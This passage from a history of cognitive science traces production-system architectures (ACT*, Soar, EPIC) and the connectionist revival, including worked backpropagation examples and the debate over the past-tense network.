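In this stretch of the graph, S3 processes the first column, then the second, then the second again. The four rules reproduce the first two moves, but the repeat needs further rules. The order in which the rules fire also depends on the rest of the list. The full list of about a dozen rules covered most of the steps in S3's graph.

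A high share is not enough, because an analyst could write a new rule for every step. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, explains that analysts therefore also compared the number of rules with the number of states the rules explained, then ran the rules as a program to check that it solved the problem. Four rules that explain only two moves would be weak evidence for the analysis. The evidence gets stronger only if the same rules keep firing through the rest of the session. *Use news* had already fired twice.

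As with GPS, the evidence was partly circular, and a person had made every judgement by hand. Waterman and Newell wrote a program, PAS-I, that produced the graph from the transcript, partly to make the analysis more objective. They also reported that almost everyone they had studied on these puzzles had a rule like *Use news*, and that everyone had a rule for retracing their steps after a contradiction.

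The method nonetheless faded. Ohlsson, who trained in it at Carnegie Mellon, argues that it had no systematic way to combine results from many people, since each transcript yielded its own problem space and rules. Simon and Newell reported that critics also faulted the theory for explaining behaviour only after the analyst had supplied the problem space. Simon and Newell agreed that they had only fragmentary answers about where problem spaces come from.

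### Twenty questions

At a Carnegie symposium in 1972, Newell commented on papers by experimental psychologists he admired. In the published version, *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973), he praised each paper but doubted that together they would ever lead to an understanding of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the time it takes to rotate an image in the mind, and 24 either-or questions that guided their experiments, such as whether people search memory serially or in parallel. Researchers seemed to hope that settling such questions one at a time would reveal the mind, as in the parlour game twenty questions, but the questions persisted.

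Newell's example was an experiment in which people hear three items in each ear at once. They find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then the other than to report them in pairs. In 1958 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears. Hundreds of papers later, a new article in *Science* attributed it to memory decay, and Newell was confident that this would not settle the question either.

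He blamed the fact that one person can do the same task by many different methods. Unless a theory limits the methods available, somebody can always propose another. Averaging over methods adds to the problem. If each person learns something suddenly but at a different time, the average rises smoothly, as if everyone had learned gradually.

A theory that limits the methods needs what programmers call a control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. Newell's chief example of a theory without one was Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's 1968 model of memory. It described the memory stores with quantitative precision, but Atkinson and Shiffrin had to invent a new procedure for using them in each experiment. Production systems were the only model of human control that Newell knew of.

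Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the task, study one complex task, such as chess, in all its parts, or keep their small experiments and build a single program that did them all, including taking in the instructions. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) traces Soar, the architecture he worked on until his death in 1992, to the third remedy.

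Newell compared identifying the mind's control structure to working out a computer's machine language from the output of its programs, without seeing the code. He thought it was possible with enough varied tasks, because each control structure implies different processing times and memory loads. But his work with Simon showed how hard it would be. They had argued that people who adapt well to a task behave as the task demands, so an observer can learn almost nothing about their mental machinery from their behaviour, except where the task strains the limits of that machinery.

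### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon stated the general claim behind this programme in a lecture published in 1976. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds structures made of symbols, has processes that create, copy, change and destroy them, and can use a structure to refer to an object or trigger another process. They hypothesized that such a system has what is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organized to be intelligent. "Necessary" means that analysis would show anything with general intelligence, including a person, to be a symbol system.

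According to LibreTexts, the hypothesis puts the brain and the computer in the same class of machine but leaves the brain's architecture open. Many researchers in this tradition took that architecture to be a production system.

Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as a claim that evidence could overturn. They cited programs that solved problems as evidence that symbol systems were sufficient for intelligence, and models of people like S3 as evidence that they were necessary. They also cited the lack of any specific rival account of intelligence. This last argument was the weakest, because neural network research, the main rival, had lost its laboratories and grants in the 1960s.

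### ACT: facts and rules

John Anderson published the first version of ACT in 1976 and a fuller one, ACT*, in 1983. ACT stores facts in a network called declarative memory, and its production rules make up procedural memory.

In ACT, when someone thinks of a thing, activation spreads from it to the facts connected to it, and rules can use the most active facts soonest. Anderson had tested the idea in 1974. People memorized sentences such as "The hippie is in the park" and then judged whether test sentences were among them. They took about 1.1 seconds to recognize a sentence if its person and place appeared in no other sentence, and nearly 1.4 seconds if each appeared in three. In the theory, a person or place has a limited amount of activation to pass on, so if it is linked to three facts, each gets about a third and retrieval is slower.

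A learner in ACT* starts with facts and uses general rules to interpret them. With practice, the facts become part of the rules. A child adding 5 and 9 first uses the rule "if the goal is to add two digits, look up their sum", and later uses the rule "if the digits are 5 and 9, the sum is 14". Each successful use also makes a rule stronger and therefore faster. Anderson (1993) reports that tutoring programs based on this account greatly sped up learning.

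### Soar: learning from being stuck

Newell and his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s. It stores all its long-term knowledge as production rules and has no separate store of facts. Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, as in the analysis of S3.

In each decision cycle, all the rules that match fire together, but they only add information and suggest what to do. A fixed procedure then weighs the suggestions and selects one operator, Soar's name for a step in the problem space. If the suggestions conflict, or if there are none, Soar has reached an impasse. It automatically sets a subgoal of resolving the impasse and searches for a solution in another problem space, whereas other production systems settle conflicts by a built-in method.

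Once it resolves an impasse, Soar builds a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions are whatever was in working memory before the impasse and contributed to the solution, and its action is the result. Suppose Soar is adding 15 and 19 and has no rule for 5 + 9. In the subgoal it counts up from 9 and reaches 14. The new rule gives the answer 14 whenever the task is to add 5 and 9. Because the counting did not depend on which column the digits were in, the rule works in every column, and Soar no longer reaches an impasse on that sum.

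Soar was meant to do all its learning by chunking. This works well for skills but is awkward for facts. To memorize a telephone number, Soar has to get itself stuck and then generate the number as the solution so that a chunk can form, whereas ACT stores the number directly.

#### How chunks produce the power law

Newell and Rosenbloom had proposed chunking in 1981 to explain a regularity in how people speed up with practice. In many tasks the time $T$ on trial $N$ roughly follows a power law:

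$$T = B\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $B$ is the time on the first trial and $\alpha$ sets how fast the time falls. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the time always takes four times as many trials. In a 1963 experiment by Robert Seibel, people used ten fingers to respond to 1,023 combinations of ten lights, and they were still getting faster after tens of thousands of trials.

Chunking can produce such a curve. Suppose a person must respond to a display of 16 items and at first takes 100 milliseconds for each item. The person learns one chunk per trial, starting with all 40 useful pairs, then 160 groups of four, 640 groups of eight and finally 2,560 whole displays. Each size has four times as many chunks as the size below it.

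| Trials so far | Items in a chunk | Chunks per display | Time (ms) | Power law with α = 0.5 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 1,600 | |
| 40 | 2 | 8 | 800 | 922 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 400 | 412 |
| 840 | 8 | 2 | 200 | 201 |
| 3,400 | 16 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The last column gives the power law that passes through the final point. Progress slows because there are more large chunks than small ones, and each comes up less often. If the number of trials $N$ needed to learn all the chunks up to size $s$ is proportional to $s^a$, and the time $T$ is proportional to $1/s$, then $T$ is proportional to $N^{-1/a}$. In the example, $a$ is 2.

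The result depends on the fourfold increase, which is an assumption about the task. If there were 40 chunks of every size, each halving would take 40 trials and the curve would be exponential. If the items were lights and every combination of 16 were equally common, there would be 65,536 whole displays to learn, and progress would slow far more than in the table.

Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort cast doubt on the power law of practice itself in 2000, when they reported that exponential curves usually fit individual people better. Averaging people who improve at different rates can produce something close to a power law even if few of them follow one. Newell had warned against this kind of error in 1973. ACT* also explained the same speed-up with different mechanisms, so researchers could not use the curve to tell which architecture was right.

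### EPIC: limits in the senses and muscles

Early production systems did not model perception or movement. David Meyer and David Kieras added both in EPIC, published in 1997. EPIC has simulated sensory processors that put symbols into working memory and motor processors that carry out actions, each with its own timing. EPIC has no bottleneck in thinking because all matching rules fire together.

The main test of EPIC was an old finding about doing two things at once. If people must respond to a tone and then to a letter, and the letter comes less than about half a second after the tone, they respond to the letter more slowly than usual. A common explanation was that the mind can choose only one response at a time. In EPIC, some of the delay arises because a single motor processor controls both hands. The rest arises because the experimenter has told people to put the first task first, so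 they adopt a strategy in which some of their rules hold back the second response.

If EPIC is right, the delay should disappear when the tasks use different senses and muscles and neither task has priority. In 2001 Eric Schumacher, Meyer and colleagues reported that after practice some people could answer a tone aloud and press a key for a picture with almost no delay. This counted against a rigid bottleneck, but Michael Byrne and Anderson showed the same year that a system firing one rule at a time could produce the same result, if each rule takes only about 50 milliseconds and the two tasks rarely need a rule at the same moment.

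| | ACT* | Soar | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | Facts and rules | Rules only | Facts and rules |
| What happens in parallel | Activation spreads among facts | Matching rules fire, then Soar selects one operator | Matching rules fire and act |
| Learning | Facts become rules; rules gain strength | Solved impasses become rules | None in the original version |
| Main cause of delay | Weakly active facts, weak rules | Number of decisions, impasses | Senses, muscles and strategy |

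### Unified Theories of Cognition

Newell made the full case for the third remedy in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), which grew out of lectures he gave at Harvard in 1987. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes the book as a record of thirty years of progress towards a general theory of mind. Newell argued that psychology had enough solid findings to support a single set of mechanisms for perception, memory, learning, problem solving and language. Soar was his candidate, though he did not claim it was the only one, and he named ACT* as an earlier attempt of the same kind.

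To connect such a theory with the brain, he sorted human action by how long it takes:

| Band | Time scale | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.1 to 10 milliseconds | A neuron (1 ms), a circuit of neurons (10 ms) |
| Cognitive | 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds | One deliberate choice (100 ms), a simple operation (1 s) |
| Rational | Minutes to hours | Planning a route, solving a puzzle |
| Social | Days and longer | Joint projects |

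People can do something that takes thought, such as choosing a reply, in about a second. A neural circuit needs about 10 milliseconds per step, so only about 100 steps can run in sequence in that time. Newell concluded that the architecture has to retrieve knowledge in about 10 milliseconds and make a simple choice in about 100. In Soar, he assigned the first time to one rule firing and the second to one decision, which let him predict reaction times from the number of steps in a model. He thought that in the rational band, a person's goals and knowledge explain most behaviour and the architecture has little visible effect.

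Reviewers based their criticism on that last point. To model S3 in Soar, a modeller has to supply the problem space, the operators and the rules that propose them, and most of what the model does follows from these. If the model behaves wrongly, the modeller can change the rules without changing Soar. The psychologists Earl Hunt and Duncan Luce made this objection in the title of their 1992 comment, "Soar as a world view, not a theory". Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice argued in 1995 that it was also unclear which parts of the Soar program were claims about the mind and which were only there to make it run, so nobody could say what a failed prediction refuted.

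Newell defended the approach by arguing that one fixed set of mechanisms covering many tasks leaves a theorist less freedom than a new model for each task, and that researchers should repair a promising theory before discarding it. The first argument holds if the tasks constrain one another. Chunking and the 100-millisecond decision carried over from task to task, but most of the rules did not, because they were written separately for different models in the book. In 1973 Newell had asked for a single system that would read the instructions for every experiment and carry them out. Soar gave its users a common language for writing such systems, but each modeller still had to work out what the person in the experiment knew.

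## Neural networks return, 1973 to 1990

Soar's users had to write most of a person's knowledge into their models by hand. A neural network could in principle learn from examples, but few psychologists of the early 1970s were interested. According to Thomas and McClelland, the dominant metaphor in cognitive psychology was the serial computer, which carries out one instruction at a time. David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, recalls in *The Architecture of Mind* that a student asked him in the mid-1970s whether his theories would be different if computers happened to work in parallel. He conceded that they might well be, but saw no harm in that, because earlier thinkers had also modelled the mind on the technology of their time.

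Researchers who kept working on networks mostly studied memory, vision and the growth of nerve connections. James Anderson of Brown University (not John Anderson, who developed ACT) and Teuvo Kohonen built memories that store many patterns in one set of weights. If the patterns are similar, such a memory responds strongly to their average, even if it has never received that average as input. People make the same mistake with dot patterns, recognizing an average they have never seen. Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician, worked out how units can compete without their activation running to extremes, and Shun-ichi Amari analysed how networks store patterns. David Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg modelled how fibres from the eye form an orderly map in the brain. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima presented the neocognitron, a layered network that recognizes a shape even after it has moved, which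 Rosenblatt's simple perceptron could not do.

This move towards psychology and neurobiology probably had a practical cause. The leading AI laboratories had little money or room for networks, and a model of memory could be useful without proving theorems, as long as it explained measurements that other theories did not.

### Why a letter is easier to see inside a word

In 1969 the psychologist Gerald Reicher briefly showed people a string of letters, covered it with a pattern, and asked which of two letters had appeared in a certain position. After WORK, for example, the choice might be between D and K. Both make a word, so the other three letters do not help people guess. People still chose correctly more often than when they had seen the letter among jumbled letters or even alone. Knowledge of words apparently affects how well people see letters, even though they need the letters to recognize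 the word.

McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, resolved the puzzle with a network that works on letters and words at the same time. It has units for the line segments that make up letters, a unit for each letter in each of four positions, and a unit for each of 1,179 four-letter words. The weights depend only on the kind of connection:

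| Connection | Weight |
|---|---|
| From a feature to a letter that contains it | 0.005 |
| From a feature to a letter that does not | −0.15 |
| From a letter to a word with that letter in that position | 0.07 |
| From a letter to any other word | −0.04 |
| From a word to each other word | −0.21 |
| From a word to its own letters | 0.30 |

Each letter has 14 possible features, and one mismatch outweighs 13 matches. Only units with activation above zero affect others. In each time step, a unit adds up its weighted inputs to get $net$ and changes its activation $a$ by:

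$$\Delta a = \begin{cases} net\,(1-a) - 0.07\,(a-r) & \text{if } net > 0 \\ net\,(a+0.2) - 0.07\,(a-r) & \text{if } net < 0 \end{cases}$$

The factors in brackets keep the activation between −0.2 and 1. The last term pulls the unit back towards its resting level $r$, which is slightly higher for common words than for rare ones.

If someone glimpses WORK but misses the part of the last letter that distinguishes K from R, the units for W, O and R in the first three positions, and for both K and R in the fourth, might each have an activation of 0.2 early on. Each letter that fits a word then adds 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.014 to the word's input, and each letter that conflicts with the word subtracts 0.008.

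| Word unit | Letters that fit | Letters that conflict | Input from letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *work* | 4 | 1 | 0.048 |
| *word* | 3 | 2 | 0.026 |
| *weak* | 2 | 3 | 0.004 |
| *wear* | 2 | 3 | 0.004 |

The unit for *work* rises fastest. When its activation reaches 0.1, it subtracts 0.021 from the input of every other word and adds 0.03 to the input of each of its letters. The K therefore gains on the R, and the stronger K gives *weak* a slight advantage over *wear*. In McClelland and Rumelhart's simulation, *work* and K both approached 0.8 and the R stayed well below, so the person would report a K.

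Reicher's finding follows from the same feedback. When the covering pattern appears, its features quickly shut down the letter units. By then, an E inside READ has received extra activation from the word, so the person is more likely to have registered it. In an experiment James McClelland and James Johnston published in 1973, people chose the correct letter 80% of the time when it was in a word and 65% of the time when it was in a row of number signs. The model scored 81% and 66%.

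More surprisingly, the model also reproduced people's ability to see letters better in strings such as MAVE, which are pronounceable but are not words. It did so without rules of English spelling, although the effect suggests that people apply such rules. In the model, MAVE activates 16 words, including *have*, *gave* and *save*, which together strengthen its letters.

The model overestimated the advantage for words with dim displays and no covering pattern, producing 10 percentage points where people showed 5. McClelland and Rumelhart had also found the weights by a long search, although they used the same weights for every experiment. McClelland later agreed with the psychologist Dominic Massaro that the model failed to explain some data that simpler models captured easily. The model also could not learn, because its makers had chosen every connection.

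### A hundred steps

In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, gave a physiological reason for modelling the mind this way. Neurons are about a million times slower than the parts of a 1980s computer, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence each second, as Newell also reckoned. A program that compared a display with 1,179 words one at a time, at 10 milliseconds each, would need almost 12 seconds. A brain has to make many comparisons at once, and it has billions of neurons to do so.

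The time limit was a strong argument against long serial programs, but a weaker one against production systems. Soar matches all its rules in parallel, and Newell fitted its timing to the same limit. Connectionists did not claim that all thought is parallel either. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) describe conscious thought as a sequence of states that changes perhaps two or three times a second. They wanted networks to explain what happens within each state. The time limit shows that much of the processing within a state has to be parallel, but not that it has to happen without rules.

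### How backpropagation trains a network

In December 1981 McClelland and Rumelhart decided to write a book on network models with Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied in Edinburgh under Christopher Longuet-Higgins before coming to San Diego. They expected the book to take six months, but it took four years. In January 1982 they started a discussion group that met twice a week and began by choosing a name for the models, "parallel distributed processing", or PDP.

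During that time they found two ways to train hidden units, the units between input and output. Hinton and the biophysicist Terrence Sejnowski developed the Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off partly at random. A trainer fixes the correct answer, lets the network settle, and records how often each connected pair of units is on together. The trainer then removes the answer, lets the network settle again, and takes the same record. The weight between two units goes up if they were on together more often with the answer in place. The method worked, but one small network needed 9,000 rounds of training, with 40 settlings in each.

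Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the book's eighth chapter, described a faster method. The delta rule changes a weight according to the error of the unit that receives the signal, but a hidden unit has no obvious error, because nobody has specified what its output should be. Backpropagation works out how far each hidden unit contributed to errors in the output. It changes the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ by:

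$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta_i\,a_j$$

As before, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a_j$ the activation of the sending unit. The error signal $\delta_i$ has one formula for output units and another for hidden units:

$$\delta_i^{\text{output}} = (t_i - a_i)\,a_i(1-a_i), \qquad \delta_i^{\text{hidden}} = a_i(1-a_i)\sum_k \delta_k\,w_{ki}$$

Here $t_i$ is the target output, and $a_i(1-a_i)$ is the slope of the S-shaped curve at the unit's current activation. The slope is greatest when the activation is 0.5, so units not yet firmly on or off change most. For a hidden unit, the sum runs over every unit $k$ that it feeds into. The calculation therefore starts at the output and moves backwards one layer at a time.

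A network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output unit is enough for exclusive-or. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit and directly to the output unit. Each of these two units also has a bias, a fixed amount added to its sum, which the rule adjusts like any other weight. Suppose the weights into the hidden unit are 1 and −1, both direct weights are 0.5, the weight from the hidden unit to the output is −2, and the biases are 0. When both inputs are on, the answer should be 0:

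1. The hidden unit's sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so its activation is 0.5.
2. The output unit's sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so it gives 0.5, which is too high.
3. The output unit's error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.25 = −0.125.
4. The hidden unit's error signal is 0.25 × (−0.125 × −2) = 0.0625.

With a learning rate of 1, the direct weights fall by 0.125 and the weight from the hidden unit falls by 0.0625. The weights into the hidden unit rise by 0.0625, because that unit inhibits the output unit and should have been more active. After the biases change too, the output for the same input falls from 0.5 to about 0.38.

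Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network of this shape with a learning rate of 0.5. After 558 passes through the four cases, the hidden unit had a bias of 2.2 and a weight of −6.4 from each input. The output unit had a bias of 6.3, a weight of −4.2 from each input and a weight of −9.4 from the hidden unit.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.90 | 6.3 − 8.46 = −2.16 | 0.10 |
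| One on | 0.01 | 6.3 − 4.2 − 0.14 = 1.96 | 0.88 |
| Both on | 0.00 | 6.3 − 8.4 = −2.1 | 0.11 |

The target outputs were 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, because the S-shaped curve reaches 0 and 1 only with infinitely large weights. Training produced a different solution to exclusive-or from the hand-built one. The trained network's hidden unit is active only when both inputs are off, while the hidden unit in the hand-built network fires when both are on.

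Networks trained with backpropagation also solved parity, the problem that Minsky and Papert had used against perceptrons. This did not contradict their theorem, which applied to perceptrons whose units each received only some of the inputs. In the new networks, every hidden unit received all of them. But the result was evidence against their judgement that extending perceptrons to several layers would be sterile.

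The method always moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, so researchers knew it could get stuck at a point where every small change increases the error, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this rarely mattered in practice, but their evidence came mostly from small problems. By 1989 Rumelhart's list of unsolved problems included how to train large networks in a reasonable time and how to ensure that they generalize correctly to new cases.

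### Earlier discoveries of the method

Others had found backpropagation before. In 1970, the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation as a way to trace rounding errors through a computer program. Paul Werbos described backpropagation in a 1974 Harvard thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences. David Parker and Yann Le Cun each published a similar learning method in 1985, and the 1986 chapter credits both.

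The San Diego group added a demonstration that hidden units could develop useful representations, and its readers had already been wondering how this could happen. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) also gave a short account in *Nature*, which reached scientists who did not read books on cognitive psychology. Werbos had no such audience in 1974, when most network researchers had left the field and few psychologists were looking for a way to train a network.

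### Why the books spread

The two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* contain 26 chapters by authors from psychology, physics, mathematics, neuroscience and computer science. They include models of speech perception, reading, memory and amnesia, and a network that learns the past tense of English verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland mainly hoped to reach cognitive psychologists, and offered the models as alternatives to those that had dominated the field for the previous decade.

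Their case against symbolic models began with what people do easily. In the 1970s AI researchers had stored everyday knowledge in "scripts", fixed outlines of events such as a restaurant meal. A child's birthday party in a restaurant draws on two scripts. Few people have a separate script for the combination, but they know roughly what to expect. It was very hard to write programs that could combine scripts in this way. Rumelhart also complained of the "fragility" of AI programs, which worked as planned but responded oddly to anything new. In a network, a new input that resembles a familiar one automatically produces a similar response. That response is sometimes wrong, but psychologists who worked on perception or memory could see why such a model might fit their data.

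The physicist John Hopfield had meanwhile described networks in mathematics familiar to physicists. In 1982 he showed that if the connections between units are the same in both directions and units change one at a time, each change lowers a quantity he called energy, so the network must end in a stable state. Rumelhart illustrated this settling with the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as facing one way or the other. A network of 16 units, with excitatory connections between compatible interpretations of the corners and inhibitory connections between incompatible ones, almost always settles on one of the two views.

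#### Software and cheaper computers

In 1988 McClelland and Rumelhart published a handbook with exercises and programs on floppy disks for a personal computer. A student could run the interactive activation model or train a network by backpropagation without writing any code. Cheaper computers made this possible, but do not explain why backpropagation appeared when it did. The exclusive-or network has seven adjustable numbers, so 558 passes through four cases take fewer than 16,000 adjustments, which a large computer of the 1960s could easily have made. Models of real tasks needed far more computation. By Rumelhart's account, a moderately difficult problem needed tens of thousands of weights and tens or even hundreds of thousands of presentations. For example, 20,000 weights and 50,000 presentations require a billion adjustments.

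#### Money before and after 1986

Early support was modest. The Office of Naval Research, which had funded the perceptron, supported the work on letter perception with the National Science Foundation, and the books with the private System Development Foundation. Rumelhart and McClelland singled out Charlie Smith of the System Development Foundation, who saw the appeal of the approach early and understood that the group needed computers.

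Funding grew after the books came out. In 1987 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, commissioned a study of neural networks and then began a research programme worth tens of millions of dollars. The money paid for many more people to build on the first results, which predated it.

#### "Connectionist pep rallies"

The change was visible within a few years. In *Connectionist Models*, the proceedings of a 1990 summer school, Touretzky, Elman and colleagues recalled that the first such school, at Carnegie Mellon in 1986, took place before networks were a "hot" topic. By 1987, MacDonald's *Connecting to the Past*, presented at the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, cited the PDP volumes as evidence of renewed interest. McClelland (1988) credits Feldman with introducing the field's new name, "connectionist models", in 1981, though Rosenblatt had called his own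 position "connectionist" in 1958.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky wrote that connectionism had grown in half a decade from "an obscure cult" into a vigorous movement. Recent meetings of the Cognitive Science Society, he wrote, "have begun to look like connectionist pep rallies". Smolensky was a member of the PDP group, but he thought it far from clear that networks could handle high-level tasks as powerfully as symbolic programs, or that researchers could test them in detail against human behaviour. He still expected connectionism to make a lasting contribution to cognitive science.

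### The controversy reopens

Olazaran describes the history of neural networks as a controversy that was settled against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In his view, evidence alone never ends a scientific dispute, because a determined opponent can always interpret it differently. A dispute ends when one side has gathered so many allies and resources that others treat its view as fact. The losing side may keep working in isolation, much as Anderson, Grossberg and Kohonen did in the 1970s, until it can challenge that view again.

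Rumelhart's account supports part of this. In 1989 he wrote that interest in networks had declined partly because of a "demonstration" that learning procedures for complex networks "could never be developed". He cited Minsky and Papert, but the passage he quoted a few pages later shows that they had offered only an intuitive judgement. The broad reading of *Perceptrons* was so established that even a leading opponent repeated it. That reading also made backpropagation look more dramatic, as if it had done something mathematicians had proved impossible.

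Technical progress probably mattered more than it does in Olazaran's scheme, because by 1986 backpropagation let anyone with a computer train the second layer, which Widrow's group and SRI had failed to do. But the revival had other causes too. The San Diego group formed before it had backpropagation, and its founders came to networks through the study of letter perception. By 1990 networks had regained their prestige and much of their funding, but symbolic work stayed ahead until the early 1990s in the citation record that Cardon and colleagues compiled for AI.

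## The argument over rules and networks, 1986 to 2002

The networks of the 1980s did best on perception and memory, where few psychologists had proposed explicit rules. Language was a harder test because linguists who disagreed about much else accepted that knowing a language means knowing rules, and children seemed to learn one such rule when they learned English verbs.

Young children use few past tenses at first, and they usually get them right, including irregular ones such as *came* and *went*. Later they also say *comed* or *goed*, which adults do not say, and these errors take years to fade. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed that children can supply a past tense for an invented verb. Told that a man is *ricking* today, they could say that he *ricked* yesterday. Most researchers thought children were applying a rule, because no child could have memorized either *goed* or *ricked*.

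### A network that learns the past tense

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the 1986 PDP volumes, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to produce the same stages without a rule. They did not deny that rules describe English well. But they pointed out that a rule can also describe the regular shape of a honeycomb, which comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and the wax contains no statement of the rule.

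Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units for the verb's stem and 460 output units for its past tense. Each input unit connected to every output unit, for a total of 211,600 weights. The network had no hidden units and learned by Rosenblatt's perceptron rule instead of backpropagation.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland had to turn words into patterns their past-tense network could process, which was hard because words differ in length and the order of their sounds matters. Following the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, they split each word into overlapping triples of sounds. *Cat* becomes #ka, kat and at#, where # marks the edge of the word. Giving every possible triple its own unit would have required about 43,000 input units, as many output units and some two billion connections. Instead, they described each sound by a few coarse features, such as "vowel", "voiced" or "made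 at the back of the mouth", and let each unit stand for a sequence of three features. For example, *came* turns on a unit that responds to a consonant that blocks airflow through the mouth, then a vowel, then another such consonant. A word with three triples turns on at most 48 units. They also switched on extra units for similar sounds, so that what the network learned about one verb would spread to others.

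They trained it in two stages, with the most common verbs first, and then tested it on verbs it had never met:

| Stage | Verbs | Regular verbs among them | Passes through the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 10 most frequent | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | Those 10 and 410 less frequent ones | 336 | 190 |
| Test | 86 rarer ones | 72 | No further learning |

After the first stage, the network did well on all ten verbs. When training included the other 410, it got worse at the irregular verbs it had already learned. For about 20 passes, forms such as *gived* and *gaved* together scored higher than *gave*. The correct forms then slowly recovered, as they do in children.

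Rumelhart and McClelland explained this dip using a network of eight input and eight output units, small enough to follow by hand. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

They first showed the network one regular pattern and the exception, 20 times each. Each output unit was then correct about 90% of the time, and with only one example of each, nothing marked either pattern as the regular one. Next they trained it on all 18 patterns, 17 of them regular. Every regular pattern with unit 7 on strengthened the connection from input 7 to output 8, which is wrong for the exception. After ten passes the network was responding to the exception as if it were regular, and after 40 it still got units 7 and 8 wrong more than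 half the time. But as its errors on the regular patterns disappeared, those patterns stopped changing the weights, and training on the exception could adjust the weights from units 1 and 4 to correct its output. After 500 passes the network was almost always right on all 18 patterns.

### What it did with new verbs

Of the 72 regular verbs in the test, the network handled most, though not in the way a person would:

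| Forms the network produced strongly | Verbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 48 | |
| The correct one and a wrong one or two | 12 | *mailed* and *membled* for *mail* |
| Only wrong ones | 6 | *slept* for *slip* |
| None | 6 | *jump*, *soak* |

Rumelhart and McClelland counted the first two rows as successes, 60 out of 72 in total. They also pointed out that the young children in Berko's study gave the regular ending to only 51% of her invented verbs. On new irregular verbs the network mostly added the regular ending, as in *catched*, but it also produced *wept* for *weep* and *clung* for *cling*.

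The network matched children in finer ways its makers had not planned. Preschoolers in a study by Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin tended to leave verbs ending in *t* or *d* unchanged, and so did the network. Children make errors such as *eated* before errors such as *ated*, and the network's errors shifted the same way. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child learning the past tense does not have to work out what the rules are, or even that there are any.

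### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the model for making precise predictions, which theories of language learning rarely did, and then examined why it behaved as it did.

Pinker and Prince's most damaging finding was that the model's dip in accuracy on irregular verbs began exactly when its training list changed from 20% regular verbs to 80%. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the change by arguing that children first learn common verbs, which are mostly irregular, and that their vocabularies then grow explosively. But in the records of four children's speech that Pinker and Prince checked, about half of each child's verbs were regular at every stage, and that share did not rise before the errors began. The errors also did not always follow a burst of new words.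 One of the children, Eve, heard adults use irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones.

The same was true of plurals. Only four of the 25 most frequent English nouns for concrete, countable things have irregular plurals, so children never go through a stage when irregular nouns dominate. Yet Adam, another of the children, said *feet* nine times, starting at two years and four months, before he first said *foots* at three years and nine months.

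A rule-based program can also produce the dip. Pinker and Prince sketched one that forms candidate rules from examples and strengthens a rule each time a verb fits it. A rule's score is its fit to the verb multiplied by its strength. A rule learned from *speak* and *spoke* might fit *speak* at 0.75 and have a strength of 1, because one verb supports it, for a score of 0.75. The rule that adds the regular ending fits any one verb less closely, say at 0.2. When two verbs support the regular rule, its score is 0.4 and the program produces *spoke*. When four do, its score is 0.8 and the program produces *speaked*. Both rules and networks produce the dip if the mixture of verbs changes in the right way, and neither does so automatically, so the dip could not decide between them.

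Several other objections concerned what the network could represent. Splitting words into triples left *slit* and *silt* with nothing in common, though speakers have often turned one such sequence into the other. The network also could not distinguish two words of the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"), because they contain the same triples. Since it received only the sound of a verb, it could not produce both *rang* for *ring* and *wrung* for *wring*. It could also have learned rules that no human language has, such as adding *t* to every word that begins with *b*, as easily as real ones.

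The most general objection was that the network had no way to represent "any stem". English speakers who made a verb from the composer's name *Bach*, pronounced with the German final sound, would add a *t* sound to form the past tense, although no other English word ends that way. A rule such as "add the ending to the stem" applies whatever the stem contains. The network had learned only which features went with which endings, and Pinker and Prince gave this as the reason it produced no past tense for *jump* and *soak*. They counted 24 failures among the 72 regular verbs, since they required the correct form and nothing else. Their standard is the better one for a model of adults, who do not hesitate over the past tense of *soak*, although Berko's results show that young children are unreliable in experiments.

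### Later networks and the 2002 exchange

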